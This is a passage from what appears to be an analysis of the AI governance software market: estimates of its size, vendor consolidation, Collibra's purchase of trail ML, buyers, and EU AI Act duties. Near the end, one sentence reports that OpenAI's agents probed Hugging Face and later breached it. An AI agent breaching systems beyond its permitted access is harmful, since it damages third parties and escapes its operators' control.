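The choice of which neighbouring products to include probably explains more of the disagreement. MarketsandMarkets counts data privacy tools and software for deploying and maintaining models, while Gartner excludes model-building platforms. MarketsandMarkets also sells reports on overlapping markets. Its *AI TRiSM Market worth $11.61 billion by 2031* (2026) starts from $3.09 billion in 2026, and its *Shadow AI Risk & Governance Market worth $8.64 billion by 2032* (2026), on AI that staff use without approval, starts from $1.39 billion.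 A tool that finds unapproved chatbots could count towards all three markets, so adding the totals would count some revenue more than once.

A still wider definition includes everyone who tests or audits AI. The British government counts about 524 firms in AI assurance in the United Kingdom, with revenue of more than £1 billion, according to Out-Law News. That revenue is several times Gartner's worldwide figure for governance platforms.

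Analysts who agree on the definition can still disagree on market size, because they must decide how much of a software suite's revenue to count as AI governance. The Microsoft suite that IDC assessed, for example, includes Defender and Entra, which many customers bought for reasons unrelated to AI. GMI gives IBM 9.5% of the market in 2025, or about $80 million, which would be half of Gartner's estimate of the entire market for that year.

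Vendors rarely publish the revenue figures that would settle how large the market is, and research firms' own revisions show how uncertain their estimates are. GMI's *AI Governance Market Size* (2025) valued the market at $197.9 million in 2024. The 2026 edition raises the 2024 figure to $615.3 million, about three times as much, and cites it as evidence that AI governance was already a distinct category that year.

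360iResearch sells two reports that give different sizes for the same market in 2026. *AI Governance Market by Component, Governance Layers, Organization Size, Deployment, End-Use* estimates it at $1.28 billion, and *AI Governance Market* estimates it at $783 million. A Chinese-language listing for the second report forecasts $22 trillion by 2032, but the stated growth rate leads to $2.2 billion, so the larger figure is presumably a decimal error.

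Small differences in assumed growth also lead to large differences in projected market size over a decade. Roots Analysis and GMI both start from about $840 million in 2025. Roots Analysis assumes growth of about 41% a year and projects a market of $26.9 billion by 2035, while GMI assumes about 31% and projects $13.1 billion. There is little market history to help choose between those rates. If the market is as small as Gartner estimates, a few large contracts could change a single year's growth by several percentage points.

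### Consolidation and Collibra's share

In its August forecast, Gartner also expects major vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms by adding AI features or integrating specialised products, because these platforms often build on systems that companies already have for governance and data. It sees more room for startups in AI application security and usage control, and expects larger security companies to buy many of these startups.

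Lauren Kornutick, the Gartner analyst interviewed for the February release, also expected governance vendors to consolidate as buyers become clearer about what they need. She warned that a takeover can make a startup financially stronger but leave its customers with a product that no longer suits them. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy see consolidation too, as companies replace separate tools with a single platform. They are less confident about incumbents, and think those that rely on manual or disconnected processes are already losing ground.

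So far, acquisitions seem to have been mainly in security and monitoring. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) lists Check Point with Lakera and F5 with CalypsoAI, apparently because the larger company bought the smaller one. The governance specialists Credo AI, Holistic AI, Monitaur and Saidot are still listed on their own.

By Gartner's reasoning, Collibra should have an advantage over these specialists, because companies that already use its data platform could add AI governance without bringing in another supplier. But Microsoft, IBM and ServiceNow would have the same advantage, and they are much larger and can bundle AI governance with software that many of Collibra's customers probably already use. AIMG ranked Microsoft, Databricks and Salesforce highest in November, although none of them is in Gartner's Magic Quadrant.

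Collibra does not appear to publish its revenue from AI governance. GMI lists Collibra as a competitor without giving its share, but GMI's other figures set a rough upper limit. The top five vendors hold 38.2% of GMI's market. IBM, SAS and OneTrust account for 25.6 points of that, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business share the other 12.6, so the smaller of those two has at most 6.3%. Collibra is outside the top five and must have less, so its AI governance revenue was under about $53 million in 2025, even on GMI's broad definition. The true figure could be far lower. For now, AI governance may be worth more to Collibra for keeping its data customers than for the revenue it earns directly.

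## Who buys the software and how regulation drives demand

Several departments usually have a say in buying an AI governance platform, because each does part of the work the software covers. Gartner describes the users loosely, as leaders responsible for AI and other technical or business leaders. The EU AI Act gives these departments a common reason to buy, but its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies that buy today are preparing early or have other reasons.

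### What each department wants

Compliance officers and lawyers at the bank with the loan-scoring model need to know which laws apply to the model, and to prove later that the bank followed them. Trustible, which sells to such teams, says risk assessments often sit in Word documents and approvals in email threads. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy advise buyers to insist on software that brings this evidence together, and report that leading platforms track more than 1,000 regulations. A lawyer at the bank would probably care more about whether the software is up to date on the few that apply to lending.

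Privacy staff focus more narrowly on whether the model uses personal data lawfully. Collibra also markets to them. It supplied the experts for *Data foundations for AI success* (2025), a webinar from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

Risk managers want risk scores so that they can review a loan model more thoroughly than a tool for summarising meetings. Trustible argues that they should score each use rather than each model, because one model can have a hundred uses. This makes sense under the EU AI Act, where the same language model could be high-risk when it ranks job applicants but not when it summarises meetings. Trustible also claims that its customers approve four times as many uses as before, but it gives no method, so the number is best read as advertising.

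The data team wants to know where the repayment records came from and whether they are good enough, and wants to avoid documenting the same table twice. Collibra has sold data catalogues and data lineage tools to these teams for years. Security staff want to find unregistered AI and stop it from doing things it should not do. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy recommend automatic discovery, though a security chief may prefer to buy it from a security vendor.

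All of these teams already have software. In its February release, Gartner forecast that large enterprises would run an average of ten GRC products by 2028, up from eight in 2025. It also suggested that buyers consider whether they could monitor AI risks with business intelligence software instead of buying a new product.

### Whether chief data officers are taking charge

Forrester wrote in its 2025 profile of Collibra that chief data officers "increasingly take ownership of AI governance", according to an excerpt that Collibra published. If so, this suits Collibra well, because the people in charge would already be its customers. Van de Maele similarly treats AI governance as a natural extension of data governance in VentureBeat's *Collibra tackles the shadow AI problem with new governance application*.

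Trustible's chief executive, Gerald Kierce, disagrees about the customer. He says his company built its platform for the people responsible for AI oversight, "not another tool built for data scientists". Each vendor describes the people it sells to as the ones in charge. Forrester has less at stake, but its "increasingly" could describe a rise from 5% of companies to 10%, or a majority. *Navigating culture to govern AI successfully*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, recommends moving governance out of the IT department, which would help Collibra only where the chief data officer works outside IT.

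The buyer's role affects which product wins. A chief data officer would probably weigh lineage heavily, where Collibra is strong. A chief compliance officer might start with audit scores, where Holistic AI and Credo AI have done well. In many companies, the data office may run the platform while compliance staff decide what counts as sufficient evidence, so Collibra would have to satisfy both.

### What the EU AI Act requires and what software can do

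The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A bank that builds its own loan model is both, while a bank that buys one is normally only a deployer and has fewer duties. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers outside Europe that sell there, so Collibra's American customers may need to comply.

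For a high-risk system, the main duties and the software's part in them are roughly these:

| Duty | Who has it | What a platform can do | What people must still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Provider | Run questionnaires, score risks, prompt new reviews | Reduce the risks and decide which remaining ones are acceptable |
| Data governance | Provider | Show lineage, store quality and bias results | Find suitable data and correct bias |
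| Technical documentation | Provider | Supply templates, keep versions, fill in known facts | Check that the document is true |
| Logging | Provider builds it in, deployer keeps the logs | Store logs or link to them | Design a system that records the right events |
| Human oversight | Provider designs for it, deployer assigns staff | Record who is responsible, send alerts | Understand the output and overrule it when necessary |
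| Correct use and monitoring | Deployer | Flag or block uses outside the approved purpose | Follow the provider's instructions and stop using a faulty system |
| Informing people | Deployer | Store notices and the dates staff sent them | Tell applicants and employees about the system |

Software helps most with documentation, because the duty is to produce a record. It helps much less with data governance, where the EU AI Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. A lineage tool can show that a bank's training data consists of ten years of its own repayment records, but it can't supply the missing repayment records for applicants the bank refused.

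To test for bias, the bank may also need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive personal data. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), widens the permission to use such data for this purpose. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Most of this is ordinary data governance, so Collibra should be well placed to help.

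Human oversight is the hardest duty to turn into software. A deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The platform can store a loan officer's name and training certificate, but it can't ensure that an officer with 200 applications a day considers each one carefully. It might flag that the officer has never overruled the model, which would at least give a manager a reason to look into it.

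Before using a credit-scoring system, a deployer such as a bank must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. A platform can provide the form and route it to the right reviewers, but the bank still decides whether to use the system and is legally responsible if the form is wrong.

A provider can avoid the heaviest duties for a system in a listed area, such as hiring, if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. The 2026 amendment simplifies the public registration of these systems, but the provider must still document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

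### The delay to the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national authorities. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. So a vendor's EU AI Act template still rests largely on the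 vendor's own reading of the law, and customers may have to redo some assessments when the other standards are published.

The Omnibus also makes two changes that reduce the work, though neither matters much to a large bank. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

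An exemption for older systems could matter more. A system already on the market or in use before the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The bank therefore has a reason to launch its loan model in November 2027 rather than January 2028, and then to avoid significant design changes. This weakens the case for buying compliance software, but to rely on the exemption, the bank would still need evidence of when it first used the model and what it has changed since. An AI inventory with a version history provides both.

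The delay's overall effect on demand is harder to judge. A company with a tight budget can put off buying for a year, and some may bet on another delay because the EU moved a deadline six days before it arrived. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, advises clients not to slow down and to use the time to find and fix gaps. Steptoe has an interest in giving this advice, but a company that has never counted its AI systems probably does need most of a year to do that work.

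The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. If she is right, most of the compliance work is still to come, and the delay has postponed demand for governance software rather than removed it. Gartner's August forecast, published after the delay took effect, is consistent with this. Gartner expects spending on AI governance platforms to grow by 68% in 2027, although the high-risk duties will not apply until December of that year.

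### Enforcement since August 2026

Enforcement of the parts of the EU AI Act already in effect began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's powers over companies that provide general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, attracted the most attention. The Commission can demand evaluations of a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

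These powers are not aimed at a bank that uses one of the models. The Commission's AI Office also supervises certain systems that a model's developer, or another company in its group, builds on that model. Other companies that use such systems answer to national authorities. For now, those authorities can enforce the bans on certain practices, the softened training duty, and transparency rules such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. They can't yet fine the bank under the Act for poor risk management of its loan model.

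### Collibra's purchase of trail ML

Collibra bought trail ML, a Munich startup founded in 2023 (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich’s trail ML to automate AI governance*, The Next Web, 5 October). Collibra did not disclose the price or how many customers the startup had. Trail ML specialises in compliance, whereas most earlier acquisitions in this area were of security and monitoring companies. The deal still fits a wider trend in data software. Analysys Mason's *Agentic AI and governance drove AI and data software providers’ acquisitions* lists AI governance and data governance among the main motives for deals in the second half of 2025.

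trail ML's software uses AI agents to work out which rules apply to a system and to check whether the company's controls are working. It covers the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO 42001 and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the underlying evidence changes, it repeats the assessment instead of waiting for an annual review.

This follows fairly directly from the Act's risk management duty, which requires a continuous process throughout a system's life. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model on a new file from the credit bureau. The old bias test no longer describes the model in use. This kind of software could detect the change, mark the test as out of date and prompt the team to run a new one. With a yearly review, the bank might rely on the old result for months. But if the agent wrongly classifies a system as not high-risk,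 none of the later checks will happen, so a lawyer should still review that classification.

trail ML also has a runtime layer that blocks an agent's action before the agent takes it, if the action would break company policy. Collibra was already promoting enforced controls for agents in September, when Gayton covered its runtime products. Buying more of this technology ten days later suggests that Collibra saw a gap to fill, or at least a quicker way to fill it than writing the software itself.

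Stan argues that automated compliance sells because "the duty is heavy and the checking is thin", and notes that the Commission's unit for frontier models has 36 people. The claim about heavy duties is well supported. The staffing figure is weaker evidence of thin checking, because the unit supervises model developers, not the banks and insurers that buy from Collibra. National authorities may turn out to be just as thinly staffed, but the figure doesn't show that. Thin checking could also reduce sales, since a company that expects no inspection may use spreadsheets instead.

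The EU AI Act probably doesn't fully explain why the market exists, although Stan writes that it does. IDC published a ranking of AI governance platforms in November 2023, eight months before the Act's final text appeared. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, so some early buyers may have been preparing for it, but others had different reasons.

### Standards, banking rules and agents

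ISO 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. NIST's framework is voluntary and offers no certification. A company following either one documents much of what the EU AI Act requires, including each system's risks and who is responsible for it. It can therefore collect evidence once and use it for all three, which makes the software easier to justify when one of the deadlines moves.

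Customers can require such evidence before a regulator does. A bank that buys recruitment software will want to know how the vendor tested it for bias, and may send a long questionnaire before signing. The vendor can answer with a certificate or a file exported from its governance platform. Trustible promises proof that satisfies "a regulator, a board, or a customer", and for a small software company the customer is probably the most urgent of the three. Some of the customer's pressure still comes from the law, because the bank is partly passing its own legal duties on to its suppliers.

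In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk that told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers validate them. This makes large banks natural buyers of AI governance software, but many already have a model inventory and may prefer to extend it.

US state laws add further requirements, and some give companies a legal reason to follow voluntary frameworks. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially follows NIST's framework or a similar one. To use this defence, a company needs records of the review and of how it followed the framework.

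AI agents create demand that depends much less on law. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance shifts toward provable control*, reports that companies want verifiable evidence of what agents did, and authorisation that depends on context. For example, an agent might be allowed to refund a customer £20 but need a person's approval to refund £2,000. Security incidents make these controls more urgent. Stan notes that OpenAI's agents probed Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in May 2026 and breached it in July. A company worried about such incidents needs software that can stop an agent's action, and a well-kept register would be of limited use.

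IDC (2026) asked 107 respondents in February which data security concerns were limiting or slowing their use of AI. The most common answer was the security limits of existing data platforms (44%), followed by industry compliance rules (39%). Regional privacy rules were at 26%. With so few respondents, the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The poll covered only data security, so it doesn't measure how much of the demand for governance software comes from regulation.

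### Gartner's forecast and the evidence that platforms work

Gartner treats regulation as the main driver of demand. In its February release, it predicts that fragmented AI regulation will quadruple by 2030 and extend to 75% of the world's economies, driving $1 billion in compliance spending. The $1 billion is close to its forecast for all spending on AI governance in 2030, so Gartner either attributes nearly the whole market to regulation or is describing the same spending in two ways. The number of laws is also a poor predictor of when companies will buy. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first high-risk duties will start more than three years later.

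The same release offers evidence that the software works. Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025 and found that those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance. The size of the gap in percentage points depends on how many organisations without a platform were highly effective. If 10% were, for example, then 34% of those with a platform were, and about two thirds of platform users still fell short.

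The platform may not have caused the difference. A company with a working AI committee, a budget and a list of its models is already good at governance, and is also likely to buy a platform. Large banks might both govern AI well and own a platform because their regulators have pressed them for years. If the organisations rated themselves, those that had just paid for a platform may also have given themselves generous scores.

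The date of the survey makes these explanations more likely. When it was conducted in spring 2025, Gartner had not yet published its first guide to the category, and at the end of that year IDC required only 25 customers for a place in its ranking. The platform users in the survey were therefore early adopters, who tend to be unusually committed. Gartner mentions no adjustment for size, industry or earlier governance work in its release. A better test would follow companies before and after they bought a platform and compare them with similar companies that did not. Gartner's claim that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20% is a projection, not a survey result.

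Vendors' surveys call for even more caution. Collibra (2026) sponsored a Harris Poll of more than 300 people in the United States, in which 72% of technology decision makers felt that AI initiatives were falling short. AI projects can fall short because the model is poor or because staff don't use it, and a governance platform would not fix either problem.
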